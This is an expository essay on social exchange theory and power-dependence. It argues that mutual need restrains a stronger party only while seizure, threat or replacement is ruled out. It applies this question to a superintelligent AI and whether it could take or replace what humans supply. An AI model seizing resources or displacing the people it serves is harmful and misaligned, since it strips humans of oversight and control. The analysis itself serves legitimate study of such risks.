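# Why exchange theory assumes that force is ruled out, and what follows for superintelligent AI

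## How does exchange theory explain power?

Social exchange theory is a body of work in sociology and social psychology that treats dealings between people as trades, in which each party gives something the other wants and expects something in return. American sociologists developed most of it in the late 1950s and the 1960s. One of its main uses is to explain power, meaning why one person, firm or country can get another to do what it would rather not do. According to the theory, A has power over B because B depends on A. This explanation seems reassuring about anyone with rare abilities, whether a surgeon, a consultant or a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly every task). It implies that as long as the able party needs things from the people it serves, those people have some power over it too.

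Homans (1958), in *Social Behavior as Exchange*, set out to revive the old idea of treating social life as trade. People exchange material goods, but also approval, prestige and help, and the cost of an exchange, as in economics, is the value of the best alternative given up. Homans took his fullest example from fieldwork by another sociologist, Peter Blau, among sixteen agents of a federal law-enforcement agency. The agents investigated firms and wrote reports that could lead to legal action, and they were often unsure how the regulations applied. Asking the supervisor would have made them look incompetent, so they asked skilled colleagues instead, against the official rules. The colleague lost working time but gained prestige, and the agent who asked got an answer but had to admit inferiority. With each further consultation, the expert gained less satisfaction and lost more to interruptions,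 while the asker lost more self-confidence. The less skilled agents therefore took many of their questions to people of about their own level, who gave worse advice but whom they could help in return.

*Exchange and Power in Social Life* (Blau, 1964) built a general theory from such cases. It defines social exchange as voluntary actions that people take because of the returns they expect from others. Unlike in a house sale, nobody fixes the return beforehand. For example, a dinner host expects some invitation back but can hardly bargain over what kind of party it will be. Power arises when one side cannot make an adequate return. Someone who regularly supplies what others need and cannot easily get elsewhere makes them dependent. Unless they can make the supplier equally dependent on them, they have to comply with the supplier's wishes or risk losing the supply.

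### Power as the other side of dependence

Blau was reworking a scheme that Emerson (1962) had published two years earlier in *Power-Dependence Relations*, and most later research on the subject starts from that scheme. Emerson began by criticizing researchers who studied power in a town by identifying the powerful people, ranking them, and calling the ranking a power structure. The same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so "X has power" means little without saying over whom. Emerson concluded that power is a property of a relation between two actors, who may be persons or groups, rather than of either actor alone.

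Exchange theory explains power within a relation by how much each party depends on the other. A's dependence on B rises with A's "motivational investment" in the goals that B can help A reach (roughly, how much A wants them) and falls with the availability of those goals outside the relation. A home builder who badly wants the house depends heavily on a lender if no other lender will have him, but much less if three others would offer similar terms. The expense and trouble of using an alternative also count, so a cheap lender in a distant city is only a partial substitute. Emerson gave the direction of both effects but no formula, because he thought only evidence could show how they combine.

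He then defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome. It is a potential, and so it exists even while A asks for nothing. Writing Pab for the power of A over B, and Dba for the dependence of B on A, he summed up the theory in two equations:

Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

A's power over B (Pab) depends on what B wants from A and where else B could get it. B's power over A (Pba) depends on the same facts about A, and either amount can change while the other stays the same. A's power advantage is Pab minus Pba, which is positive when B is the more dependent party and negative when A is.

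To put numbers into the equations, we need a measure of dependence. Blegen and Lawler (1989), in *Power and Bargaining in Authority-Client Relations*, divide the value of the goal by the number of alternative sources. This ignores how good the alternatives are, so five bad lenders would reduce a borrower's dependence more than one excellent lender. Blau had a better measure, which made dependence a function of the gap in value between what a supplier provides and the next best alternative. An employee depends on an employer to the extent that the present job is better than the next best job on offer.

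Measuring by the gap distinguishes need from dependence, which people treat as the same thing in ordinary speech. Need is how much a party wants a good or service, whoever supplies it. Dependence is how much worse off the party would be if it had to get it in the next best way. Everyone needs bread, but hardly anyone in a city depends on a particular baker. Blau also noticed that using this kind of power reduces it. When an employer cuts the pay of dependent workers, their job becomes less attractive compared with other jobs, which narrows the gap that allowed the pay cut.

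### An expert and a client

In an invented example, a client values an expert's service at 100 and could get a poorer version elsewhere worth 60. The expert values the client's materials at 100 and could get others worth 60 from another source. Each party's dependence on the other is 100 minus 60, or 40. By Emerson's equations, each therefore has power of 40 over the other, and neither has a power advantage.

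Suppose the expert now demands a favour that would reduce the client's benefit from 100 to 70. The client agrees, because it could get only 60 elsewhere. The client can demand an equally large favour, and the expert would agree for the same reason. If the expert instead demands a favour that would leave the client with only 50, the client goes to the other supplier. The expert then has to use its second source of materials, and both parties lose 40, so breaking off the relation hurts them equally.

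By this argument, an expert that needs its clients cannot dominate them. The expert may know far more than the client about everything that matters to the service, and the client may be helpless without it. But power depends on how much each side needs the other, and the expert's knowledge increases only the client's dependence. The client's power over the expert comes from what the expert wants and cannot get as well elsewhere, and expertise alone does not remove that need.

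The argument is sound up to a point, but people who make it usually say "needs" where they should say "depends". In the table below, both needs stay at 100 and only the next best sources change.

| Case | Client's next best source | Expert's next best source | Client's dependence | Expert's dependence | Expert's power advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have a fair substitute | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
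| The expert finds another client almost as good | 60 | 95 | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Neither has much of a substitute | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

When the expert finds another client, it needs materials as much as before, but it can now demand almost as much as it likes from this client, because it would lose only 5 if the client left. Many real experts are in this position. Blegen and Lawler consider doctors and patients, professors and students, and officials and citizens. They assume that both sides care roughly equally about the patient's recovery or the student's learning. Power is unequal because a hospital gives a doctor many patients, while a patient has few doctors. The patient still has some power, since the doctor's standing with employers and colleagues depends partly on whether patients follow the treatment and get better.

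In management consulting, superior knowledge does not guarantee power, because the market can favour the client. Nikolova and Devinney report in *Influence and Power Dynamics in Client-Consultant Teams* that most writers on the trade have described consultants as powerful and clients as dependent. Others point out that it is a buyer's market, and research on the professions calls professionals' economic dependence on the people who pay them "client capture". From interviews with 19 consultants and 13 clients, Nikolova and Devinney concluded that nobody can tell before a project starts which side will have more power.

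### How unequal relations change

Emerson did not expect an imbalance to last. A party with an advantage is tempted to use it, and the use of it gives the weaker party a reason to change something. Sometimes the weaker party only learns to mind less, by adjusting its values until the demands stop hurting. Emerson called this cost reduction, and it can leave the imbalance exactly where it was. What he called balancing operations change the dependence itself. His illustration is two children who have only each other to play with and who therefore take turns. A third child moves in and makes friends with one of them, A, but not with the other, B. A now depends less on B and gradually gets his own way more often. There are four ways back towards balance, in Emerson's numbering:

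1. B comes to want less of what A provides, as when the child loses interest in playing together.
2. B finds other sources, such as new friends or, for the home builder, a new lender.
3. B gives A a reason to value the relation more, often by offering status, which costs the giver little and which many people prize.
4. A loses its alternatives, typically because the weaker parties combine and deal with A as one, as workers do in a union.

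The scheme gives exactly four moves because there are two dependences, and each depends on wanting and availability. A client could try any of them when the expert has another client who is nearly as good. For example, if the two clients agree to supply the expert only on joint terms, the value of the expert's next best source might drop from 95 back to 60. The expert's power advantage of 35 would then disappear, even though neither client had learned anything about the expert's trade.

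Emerson reported some support for his theory from two experiments. People conformed more to a group the more they had invested in it, and less when other groups accepted them, as his definition of dependence predicts. Weak members also formed coalitions to control strong ones. He gave each result only a line and no figures, so the results are only encouraging. He did not claim that balance always returns. Circumstances determine which balancing operation takes place, and they can block some of them. For example, a child with no other playmates within reach may give up on playing.

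### Balance leaves power in place

Thomas Hobbes thought in the seventeenth century that when two parties have equal power over each other, the power cancels out. *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* (Read, 2012) quotes his remark that "equal powers opposed, destroy one another". Blau comes close to the same view because he counts as power only what remains after subtracting the restraints that the other side can impose. On his definition, equal interdependence means a lack of power.

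Emerson disagreed, comparing two casual friends with Leopold and Loeb, who committed a murder together in 1924. Both relations might be perfectly balanced, yet the casual friends can barely influence each other, while each of the murderers could exert profound control over his partner. It might even make sense, he added, to say that the relation itself controls such a pair. In the table, the expert's advantage is zero both when each side depends on the other by 40 and when each depends by 90, but in the second case either party could demand a favour more than twice as burdensome before the other walked away.

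This disagreement is partly about words, since Blau and Emerson would agree on all the figures. But Emerson tracked both the difference between the two dependences, which is the power advantage, and their average, which subtraction discards. He called the average the cohesion of the relation, and Lawler (1992) builds on it in *Power Processes in Bargaining*. If a union adds to its strike fund while management stockpiles goods to sit out a lockout, for example, each gains power over the other. Drawing on research into dependence and mutual deterrence, Lawler argues that bargainers use more conciliatory and fewer hostile tactics when the total power in a relation is high, and more hostile ones when power is unequal.

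Lawler and Yoon, in *Commitment in exchange relations*, tested a related prediction in three laboratory experiments. Partners with more equal power and more total power over each other tended to stay together despite attractive alternatives, give each other small gifts, and invest in joint ventures. Companies may behave similarly. Gulati and Sytch (2007) describe an argument by Casciaro and Piskorski that a weaker firm can more easily bring about a merger with a stronger partner when the two depend heavily on each other.

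The peaceful version of the argument therefore has some experimental support, in addition to simple arithmetic. In the laboratory, parties who depend on each other heavily and about equally do seem to treat each other better than parties who don't. If the same holds for the expert and the client, both would make demands and concessions, and neither would rule the other.

All of this depends on the 60 that the expert gets without the client's cooperation. So far, that figure has represented materials from another willing supplier. But Blau listed four alternatives to complying with a supplier: offering something in return, going elsewhere, doing without, and taking by force. If the expert can take the client's materials by force, does the balance still hold?

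## Where does the theory rule out force?

The balance fails if the expert can easily take the materials, and Blau would have agreed. He left robbery out of his definition of exchange, which is mostly a matter of terminology. But he also made the absence of force a condition for a supplier to have power, and the argument that experts cannot dominate clients they need relies on that condition. The condition is easy to overlook because the police and the courts usually prevent the use of force in ordinary life.

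### The hold-up and the jeweller

Blau illustrated the limits of exchange with two people who give away money. One gives it to a robber who is pointing a gun at him. The other gives it to the poor because his conscience demands it, and he expects no gratitude. Blau admitted that both could be called trades, of money for life and of money for a clear conscience, but he preferred to exclude them. By contrast, someone who stops giving to beggars when they show no gratitude is taking part in an exchange. The robbery is excluded because Blau's definition covers only voluntary actions, and he did not count physically coerced actions as voluntary.

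Blau wanted to keep the theory from becoming empty. If every dealing between people counts as an exchange, no observation could show them doing anything else. People often act out of fear of others, of God or of their conscience, and he saw nothing to gain from describing such acts as exchange. The political scientist Baldwin, in *Power and Social Exchange* (1978), objected that Blau asserts this without proving it. The objection is fair, but it only concerns how to define exchange, and we can't learn from a definition how often people rob each other or what would stop them.

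Force came up again when Blau defined power. A customer can get a jeweller to give up a diamond ring by paying for it, and a gangster can do the same with a gun. Blau wanted to distinguish these cases, which is harder than it looks. Suppose someone offers you 100 dollars to do a job, and someone else threatens to take 100 dollars from you unless you do it. Either way, you will be 100 dollars better off if you do the job than if you refuse. Blau compared the outcomes with what you had at the start. The offer can make you richer than you were before, while the threat can only make you poorer. He counted the threat as power and the offer as a different kind of influence.

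By itself, this would mean that employers have no power over their workers, since wages are a reward. Blau therefore added that a regular reward becomes part of the starting point. Workers who expect their wages experience dismissal as a punishment, even though the employer merely stops paying. His final definition of power covers both punishing people and withholding what one regularly supplies to them. Blau's account of power therefore includes the gunman, whom his account of exchange leaves out.

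Both the robber and the gangster make threats, and a threat works only if the victim complies. Blau distinguished threats from direct physical coercion because a threatened person still has a choice, and some people prefer the punishment. This makes his hold-up an awkward example of involuntary action, since the man with the wallet also chooses. The encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Power* likewise explains that dragging, imprisoning or killing someone requires no decision from the victim, whereas a threat may fail against a person who is ready to die for a cause.

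Seizure, or taking a thing without its holder's cooperation, is like dragging in this respect. A burglar who empties the shop at night does not need the jeweller to hand over anything. The burglar is the more important case for the expert and the client, because the client's power over the expert is the ability to refuse, and a refusal does not stop a burglar.

### Taking by force as an alternative to compliance

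Early in his book, Blau considered a person who regularly needs someone's help and has nothing to offer in return. This person can force the other to help, get help elsewhere, or manage without it. If none of these is possible, the person has to submit. Blau credited the sociologist Talcott Parsons with the options of going elsewhere and doing without, but not with force. He then called the supply of needed services only the second-to-last source of power. He called physical coercion the "ultimate source" and said it gives a more absolute power over a narrower range of things.

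When Blau set out the theory of power in full, he added the option of offering something in return and moved force to third place. His four options rework Emerson's four balancing operations, three of which became doing without, going elsewhere and offering something in return. Blau replaced the fourth, the coalition of weaker parties, with force, and cited Emerson's page on coalitions when explaining it, because there is strength in numbers.

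But forming a coalition is different from seizing property. Workers who bargain together still trade with the employer, who can no longer hire someone else. If they occupy the factory and run it themselves, they no longer need the employer's agreement. Blau thought that unions and workers' parties can both withhold labour and use coercion, for example by holding a sit-down strike or winning control of the government.

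Blau summed up his scheme in a table. For each alternative to compliance, he gave the condition that lets people use it and what a supplier needs in order to block it. His entries, slightly reworded, were these:

| Alternative to compliance | What makes people independent | What the supplier's power requires |
|---|---|---|
| Offer something in return | Resources that the supplier wants | Indifference to what others offer |
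| Get it elsewhere | Other suppliers | A monopoly over what others need |
| Take it by force | Coercive force | Law and order |
| Do without | Ideals that lessen needs | Materialism and other values that sustain needs |

"Law and order" belongs in the same column as monopoly and indifference because it too gives suppliers power, though we usually think of it as a public good. A monopoly stops people from getting what they need elsewhere, and law and order stops them from taking it by force. A supplier has power over people who need the supply only while something keeps them from seizing it. Suppose a baker has the only bread in a hungry town. With police at the door, the baker can demand almost anything for a loaf. Without them, the neighbours can break in, and the baker loses that power even though the neighbours are as hungry as before.

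Blau thought supporting law and order was probably among the most important ways to protect power that comes from owning things. He paired this support with resistance to political control of exchange, because a state strong enough to stop theft can also regulate prices or take property. Owners therefore want a state that prevents others from using force against them and uses little against them itself. They also come to depend on whoever keeps order. Blau's examples of monopolies include the police, when only they can protect people from violence.

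He restated the whole condition in the sentence after his discussion of the table. Someone who can provide better benefits than people can get elsewhere has a strong claim to power if people need those benefits and the benefits "cannot be extracted by force".

Blau mostly had in mind rich suppliers and the poorer people who need them, such as employers and workers. But the same row of the table applies to the client, who supplies the materials. All of the client's power over the expert comes from the expert's need for those materials. According to Blau, the client keeps that power only if the expert can't simply take them. A client who feels safe because the expert needs them is therefore also relying on the police to stop the expert from taking the materials by force.

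The expert's service is harder to take by force than the materials are. The client could steal a finished report but not the skill that produced it, so it could only force the expert to do more work by making threats. Blau remarked that physical force protects perfectly against another person's power, since killing or imprisoning them ends any threat from them, but is an imperfect way to exercise power, since people can choose death over compliance. Force is therefore more useful to a party that wants things, as the expert does here, than to one that wants work.

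### Why someone may be unable to use force

Blau gave three reasons why a party may be unable to take what it needs. It may be too weak, norms may effectively prohibit it from using force, or the benefit may be one that loses its significance when people give it under duress, as love and social approval do. He did not develop the point, but the three reasons protect whoever holds the benefit in quite different ways.

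Weakness is relative, and it can change. The hungry neighbours may each be too weak to rob the baker alone but strong enough to do it together. If only the expert's weakness protects the client, that protection ends once the expert becomes strong enough to use force.

Norms can restrain a party that is strong enough to take what it wants by force. The word "effectively" in Blau's sentence is important because a law against theft protects the client if the expert expects punishment or would be ashamed to break it, but not if the expert would lose nothing by ignoring it. Blau also argued that people begin to exchange before they share any norms, which leaves open what keeps them from robbing each other at that stage.

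When a benefit loses its worth under duress, the holder is safe even from an overwhelmingly strong party with no scruples. Threats do not produce genuine admiration, for example. Few goods are like this. Blau observed that approval and affection lose value even when people openly barter for them, because their worth depends on their being genuine, while practical services remain valuable whatever the motive behind them. Stolen bread is as filling as bought bread, and the client's materials are much more like bread than like admiration. Advice is in between, since a frightened adviser may still give good advice but could also give bad advice that is hard to detect.

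Whether need would restrain a much stronger party depends on these three things. Weakness and norms are more than enough to keep a surgeon in a well-policed city from using force, so nobody has to think about them. For a superintelligence, we have to ask whether it would be too weak to take what it needs, whether any norm would effectively prohibit taking it, and whether the things it wants from people would keep their value if it took them.

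### Need without dependence

In the invented example, allowing force would reduce the expert's dependence on the client. That dependence was 40, the gap between the client's materials, worth 100, and another supplier's, worth 60. If the expert could instead seize the client's materials at a cost of 10, seizure would be worth 90. It would replace the other supplier as the expert's next best way of getting materials, and the expert's dependence on the client would fall to 10. If seizure cost nothing, dependence would fall to zero, even though the expert would need the materials as much as before.

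To put this generally, let V be the value of the materials to the expert, s the value of what it could get from another willing supplier, and c the cost of seizure. If the client refuses to deal, the expert will choose the better of s and V − c. Its dependence D is the gap between V and that choice:

D = V − max(s, V − c) = min(V − s, c)

The expert's dependence is therefore the smaller of the loss from switching suppliers (V − s) and the cost of taking (c). If c is smaller, the expert's need no longer affects its dependence. Suppose its need doubles, so that V is 200, while the other supplier's materials are still worth 60. The loss from switching rises from 40 to 140, but the expert's dependence on the client is still 10.

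The formula assumes that the materials are worth as much after the expert seizes them as before. If they are worth less afterwards, V − c becomes W − c, where W is their value after the seizure. With W, the table below can include Blau's reasons why force may be unavailable. The client's dependence on the expert is 40 in every row.

| Case | Expert's need | Best it can do without the client's agreement | Expert's dependence | Expert's power advantage |
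|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure is impossible | 100 | 60, from another supplier | 40 | 0 |
| The expert is weak, so seizure costs 70 | 100 | 60, from another supplier | 40 | 0 |
| Seizure costs 10, but the law adds a penalty of 60 | 100 | 60, from another supplier | 40 | 0 |
| Seizure costs 10, but only 30 of the value survives it | 100 | 60, from another supplier | 40 | 0 |
| Seizure costs 10 | 100 | 90, by seizure | 10 | 30 |
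| Seizure costs nothing | 100 | 100, by seizure | 0 | 40 |

Mutual need therefore does not imply mutual dependence. In the last row, each party needs what the other has as much as in the first row, but only the client depends on the expert. If the expert would lose 10 by seizing the client's materials, the client's power over it falls to 10. The expert would still give up 8 to grant a small favour rather than seize the materials, but it would not give up 30.

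Force shifts power even more in relations that looked especially secure because neither party had a good substitute for the other. Each depended on the other by 90, and Lawler would expect such bargainers to be conciliatory. But the client was protected only as long as the expert also lacked alternatives. If the expert can seize the materials at a cost of 10, its dependence drops to 10 while the client's remains at 90. The expert then has a power advantage of 80, compared with 30 when both sides had fair substitutes.

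Even these figures may understate the change, because they count only what the expert gains from being able to take the materials, and the client may also have more to lose. Suppose that both parties have fair substitutes again, and that losing its materials would reduce the client's next best outcome from 60 to 40. The client now depends on the expert by 60, partly for the service and partly for being left alone. Blau similarly wrote that the threat of punishment creates dependence indirectly. An expert that could obviously seize the materials can get better terms without doing so, just as a borrower with a second lender gets better terms without visiting that lender.

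The result now depends on the cost of seizure, which the example assumed was 10. A realistic figure would include later losses as well as the trouble of the seizure itself. If a robbed client stopped producing materials, for example, the expert would lose everything it would have received in later years. That could easily raise the cost above 40, and seizure would then make no difference to the expert's dependence. But we would have to show this from the facts of the case, because it does not follow from the expert's need for the materials.

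### Did Emerson leave room for force?

Since these calculations use Emerson's idea of dependence, it matters whether his theory allows for force. Molm (1997) argued in *Punishment and coercion* that most exchange theorists considered only the costs people incur through their own part in an exchange, and omitted the costs one person imposes on another. In her reading, Homans and Blau explicitly excluded punishment and coercive power, and Emerson did so implicitly. Homans is a less clear case than Blau, since Baldwin reports that the 1974 edition of Homans's main book analysed "your money or your life" as an exchange.

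The ninth footnote in Emerson's article seems to contradict Molm. The psychologists John French and Bertram Raven had distinguished five forms of power, which Blau also listed in a footnote: coercive power, reward power, legitimate power, expert power, and referent power (which comes from people wanting to be like someone they are attracted to). Emerson expected readers to think that his theory covered only reward power, but he wrote that his concept of dependence was general enough to cover "most if not all" of these forms.

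Emerson was right that his definition covers threats. A man facing a robber badly wants to stay alive, and at that moment he can do so only if the robber doesn't shoot. By Emerson's definition, he depends heavily on the robber, who therefore has great power over him. But Emerson never used the definition this way. He described goals as gratifications and rewards, and his examples are about playmates, dates and home loans. None of his balancing operations involves disarming anyone. So Molm correctly describes the theory Emerson developed, even though Emerson's definition would have allowed a broader one.

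A further problem is that seizure does not seem to be power in Emerson's sense. He said that any measure of power must refer to a change in the other party's conduct, and the burglar doesn't change the jeweller's conduct. If seizure has a place in the theory, it must be as one of the taker's alternatives. Emerson wrote that A's dependence on B falls as A's goals become more available "outside of the A-B relation", but it is unclear whether taking B's own property counts as outside.

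There is some reason to think that robbing the client doesn't count as an alternative to trading with them. The materials still come from the client, and the robbery takes place between the same two parties. When Emerson explained what he meant by alternatives, he first mentioned other social relations, such as a second lender or a new friend.

However, he called these only the most notable alternatives, which allows for others. He also said that A depends on B when appropriate actions by B help A reach a goal. An expert who seizes the materials needs no such action from the client, so as far as dependence is concerned, the expert gets them outside the relation.

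Emerson's equations give a stronger reason to count seizure as an outside alternative. Suppose the expert could seize the materials at a cost of 10, but we don't count this and leave its dependence at 40. The equations then give the client power of 40 over the expert, so the client should be able to get a favour that costs the expert 30. But the expert would refuse and seize the materials, since that costs only 10. If we count seizure, the equations correctly give the client power of 10. Emerson counted the costs of using an alternative, so the theory can already account for the cost of seizure.

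Emerson's equations can therefore still hold when force is introduced, but some of his balancing operations stop working. In the earlier example, two clients restored the balance, with a dependence of 40 on each side, by agreeing to supply the expert only on joint terms. If the expert can seize the materials at a cost of 10, the same agreement leaves it with an alternative worth 90. Its dependence then never rises above 10, so refusing to sell gives the clients little power over it. If they can also guard their stores, they raise the cost of seizure, and their power over the expert rises with that cost until it reaches 40.

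## Can exchange theory be widened to include force?

Blau excluded robbery from exchange by definition, but the definition can be changed. Baldwin changed it by restating the robber's demand as "You give me your money, and I will let you keep your life", which has the same form as any other trade. If this restatement works, exchange theory never had to exclude force, and two armed parties who need each other might keep each other in check just as two traders do. The restatement works for threats but not for seizure, and laboratory experiments suggest that the difference between them is large.

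### "Your money or your life" as a trade

Baldwin suspected that the phrase "your money or your life" has a bad name because people associate it with outlaws. A physician may tell a patient that he will die within a year unless he can afford an expensive operation. The patient also has to choose between his money and his life, but calling that an exchange sounds much less odd.

Blau excluded robbery from exchange because the victim does not act voluntarily. Baldwin replied that we can't say whether someone is willing to do something without knowing the terms. He thought that few professors would work on an assembly line for three dollars an hour, but few would refuse a million. A robbery victim who hands over his wallet is likewise choosing the less bad of two options. Anyone who tries to influence him, with a wage or a gun, does so by changing what he would gain or lose from each option.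 Baldwin therefore saw little use in sorting actions into voluntary and involuntary ones.

He also imagined someone who wants a loaf of bread from a baker's shop. This customer could pull out a gun, beg on his knees, offer a million dollars, or pay the marked price. Each method might work and each has drawbacks, but paying the marked price is usually the best bargain. The customer therefore chooses between buying and robbing by comparing their drawbacks. This is a useful way to think about a much stronger party, but it isn't reassuring, because the baker is safe only while robbery would leave the customer worse off than paying.

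Homans came to a similar view. The word "power" did not appear in the 1961 edition of his main book, but the 1974 edition had a chapter on power and authority. He now treated power as a feature of exchanges in which one party gains less than the other, compared with its alternatives. The party that gains less has more power because it can more easily walk away, a point Emerson had made in different terms. Homans let either side use rewards or punishments, so one party could use a threat to obtain a reward or to counter another threat. He suspected that coercion was much rarer than the use of rewards.

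According to Molm, the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley wanted their theory to cover every way in which two people's outcomes depend on each other. As early as 1959, they therefore included punishment among the possible costs of dealing with someone, so they had no need to revise the theory to add it.

Widening exchange theory to include threats shows that the victim has some power too. Suppose only the manager of a bank knows the combination of the safe. A robber who shoots the manager gets nothing, so he depends on the manager's cooperation, and a manager who realises this may be able to bargain. Baldwin borrowed a related point from the political scientist Jack Nagel, that a criminal who has to commit a crime to get his way has already changed his own behaviour, to his own disadvantage, because of the victim's reluctance.

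### What separates a threat from an offer

The physician still differs from the robber, because the patient would be dying anyway, whereas the victim would keep both his money and his life without the robber. To tell a threat from an offer, we need a baseline, a starting point from which to measure gains and losses.

Blau had measured rewards and punishments against what people had before. Baldwin's 1971 article *The Power of Positive Sanctions* made this baseline more exact by defining it as what a person expects to have when someone starts trying to influence them. A reward leaves the person better off than they expected, and a punishment leaves them worse off. A bonus of 100 dollars is not a reward to an employee who expected 200. Telling a man that you will punch him next week is not a threat if he knows he will be hanged at sunrise.

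The economist Thomas Schelling concluded that threats and promises are two aspects of the same tactic, since a promise to reward people who comply implies that those who refuse will go without. Baldwin answered that withholding a reward punishes only people who expected to get it. An employer who says that nobody will get a bonus without working hard is making a threat the day before the usual Christmas bonuses, when workers expect one, but an offer the day after.

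This baseline is unstable because expectations change, and a strong party can change them on purpose. Baldwin described a man in a boat who offers to stop tipping it if his companion will row. The companion will see this as a reward only if the man is already tipping the boat. Offering to pull a thorn out of someone's foot is different from threatening to stick one in, but a person who has already stuck one in can then offer to pull it out. In a footnote to his later article, Baldwin applied this to robbery. A mugging is over before the victim gets used to the idea of dying. Hijackings and concentration camps last longer, and some victims have thanked their captors for letting them live, which is a reward by Baldwin's definition.

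We could use a moral baseline instead. *An Analysis of Coercion* (1988) separates a descriptive reading of coercion from a normative one and warns that confusing them does harm. On a normative reading, we might set the baseline at what the prisoner has a right to. He has a right to live, so the captor is threatening him no matter how long the imprisonment lasts. This seems the better answer about prisoners, but it assumes a rule against force, which Baldwin's wider definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

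Emerson's equations don't require a choice between these baselines, because they compare what each party gets with a deal and without one, whatever we call the terms. For the same reason, we can't use them to judge whether anybody would want to live under a deal. Molm (1997), in *Introduction and overview*, called the exchange theorists' view of power "strikingly benign" compared with older views of power as coercion. The theorists' usual examples were trades such as esteem for advice. If we add trades such as money for not being shot, mutual dependence no longer implies that both parties are better off for having met.

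### Threat, seizure and replacement

Baldwin claimed only that most power relations fit the language of exchange, and he named some that don't. Suppose A secretly controls the heating in B's room and turns it up until B takes off a sweater. A has got B to do something B would not otherwise have done, which is how the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power. But A has offered nothing and threatened nothing, so it is hard to find a trade. The psychologist Dorwin Cartwright had raised this objection to exchange theories of power, and Baldwin accepted it.

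Seizure is even further from exchange than turning up the heat is, because someone who turns up the heat still wants B to do something, while a burglar wants only the jeweller's jewels.

Force can also take the form of replacement, where one party removes the other and puts something more productive in its place. Suppose the client in the earlier example makes the materials in a workshop. The expert could seize this year's materials and leave the client there, perhaps to make more next year, or could replace the client by turning him out and filling the workshop with better machinery.

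| Form of force | What the expert needs from the client | What the client's refusal does | Who makes next year's materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Compliance | Leaves the expert with only the harm it threatened | The client |
| Seizure | Nothing, once the materials exist | Nothing | The client, if he keeps working |
| Replacement | Nothing | Nothing | The machinery |

Blau called force a perfect protection against another person's power but an imperfect way of exercising power. Killing or imprisoning the victim usually ends whatever he was supplying. Someone who can replace the victim gets that protection without losing the supply.

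Replacing the client can make the expert's dependence on the client negative, whereas seizure can only reduce it to zero, because seized materials are worth at most what the expert would have got by trading. Suppose the machinery would produce materials worth 150 to the expert, less 20 for removing the client and installing the machinery. The expert's next best alternative is then worth 130, while trading is worth 100. Its dependence is 100 minus 130, or −30, so it would gain by ending the relation even if the client asked for nothing.

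The figure would be the same for an ordinary supplier whose materials were worth 130. But the expert would then leave, and the client would keep the workshop and look for another customer, whereas replacement leaves the client without a workshop. He might still dissuade the expert with a concession worth more than 30, and Baldwin could fairly call that an exchange. But if the machinery were worth 400, the client would probably have nothing good enough to offer.

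Exchange theory can treat threats as trades, and it can include numbers for seizure and replacement when calculating dependence. But it can't supply those numbers, because they depend on how hard it is to overpower someone and how good the substitute would be, which are not facts about exchange.

### What people do when they can punish each other

Exchange theorists mostly kept force out of their experiments too. *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel 2016) traces the standard design to an experiment that Karen Cook, Emerson and two colleagues published in 1983. Subjects take random positions in a network and negotiate in pairs over how to divide a fixed amount of money. Neither can take the money without the other's agreement, and if they fail to agree before time runs out, both get nothing.

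Under rules like these, coalition formation, one of Emerson's balancing operations, works well. In 1984, Cook and Gillmore gave two weak subjects the chance to combine against a stronger one. Coalitions formed, more often when the imbalance was severe, and the coalition and the stronger subject then divided the profits almost equally. But the stronger subject could not take the money from a coalition that refused its terms.

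Molm spent ten years studying what happens when subjects can hurt each other. Molm (1997), in *An experimental setting for studying power in exchange relations*, describes undergraduates who sat in small isolated rooms and used computers to add small sums to other students' money or subtract small sums from it. Each decided alone whether to reward a partner, without negotiating or knowing what the partner would do in return. Molm accepted that this looks nothing like a family or a war, but argued that artificial conditions are an advantage for testing a theory.

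Molm's chapter *The early research* covers the first phase of the project, five experiments comparing the power to reward with the power to punish. The most surprising result was how little the subjects punished. Emerson had assumed that people with a power advantage will use it. In *The structural determination of power use*, Molm argues that this holds only for rewards. Someone with two possible partners uses reward power without meaning to, since each time she deals with one she neglects the other, who then has a reason to offer more. But a person has to decide to punish, and has to time the punishment so that the partner connects the loss with having failed to give.

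Even subjects with a strong incentive to coerce punished at very low rates, and they gave it up before it could have changed their partner's behaviour. The people with most reason to punish were those who got few rewards from partners with better options. They had the power to force more out of those partners and seldom used it. Molm found three restraints:

- **Fear of loss.** Punishing a partner put at risk what the subject was already getting, because the partner could stop giving or hit back. Molm's chapter *Dependence and risk* draws on theories of decision making to explain why this risk weighed so heavily.
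- **Dependence.** Subjects who badly needed a partner's rewards had a motive to coerce that partner, but they also had the most to lose from a quarrel.
- **Fairness.** People compare what they get with what they expected or with what others get, and the comparison can make them satisfied or angry. Molm's chapter *Injustice and risk* treats norms of fairness as a further limit on the use of power.

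Molm's chapter *The effects of coercion* reports that when she removed the risk of retaliation, subjects used coercion more, and it worked better. In another test, she arranged the experiment so that people with an advantage in punishing would use it, as people with an advantage in rewarding normally do. The power to punish then affected the distribution of rewards as much as the power to reward did. Punishment had seemed weak in the earlier experiments because people rarely used it.

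Other research also suggests that retaliation matters a great deal. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* reviews evidence that punishers use up resources when they punish and lose more if the target retaliates. When retaliation is possible, punishment can lower people's earnings even in long relationships. Laboratory studies often find that the option to punish makes groups more cooperative, but *Punishment*, a review of this work, notes that most of these studies prevent targets from retaliating, for example by reshuffling groups every round.

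We have to check Molm's conditions before using her results to predict what a much stronger party would do. Her chapter *A theory of coercion in social exchange* limits the theory to relations in which each party can both reward and punish the other. It also assumes that nobody can change the structure of the relation or avoid a partner's rewards and punishments. Her subjects could not disarm, hide from or replace a partner. Their choices changed only the other person's money, so punishing someone benefited the punisher only if that person then gave more. These experiments on threats show that people who can hurt each other mostly avoid doing so.

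### Destroying compared with taking

David Willer, another sociologist, ran experiments in which some subjects could keep what they took. In *External Threat as Coercion*, Emanuelson and Willer compare these with their own newer experiments and argue that coercion is not a form of exchange, because only the victim hands anything over, and the victim gets hurt if the two sides fail to agree. In a sale, both sides hand something over, and nothing happens if the sale falls through. Baldwin could reply that the victim of coercion receives safety. Both descriptions fit the events, and the experimental results don't depend on which we prefer.

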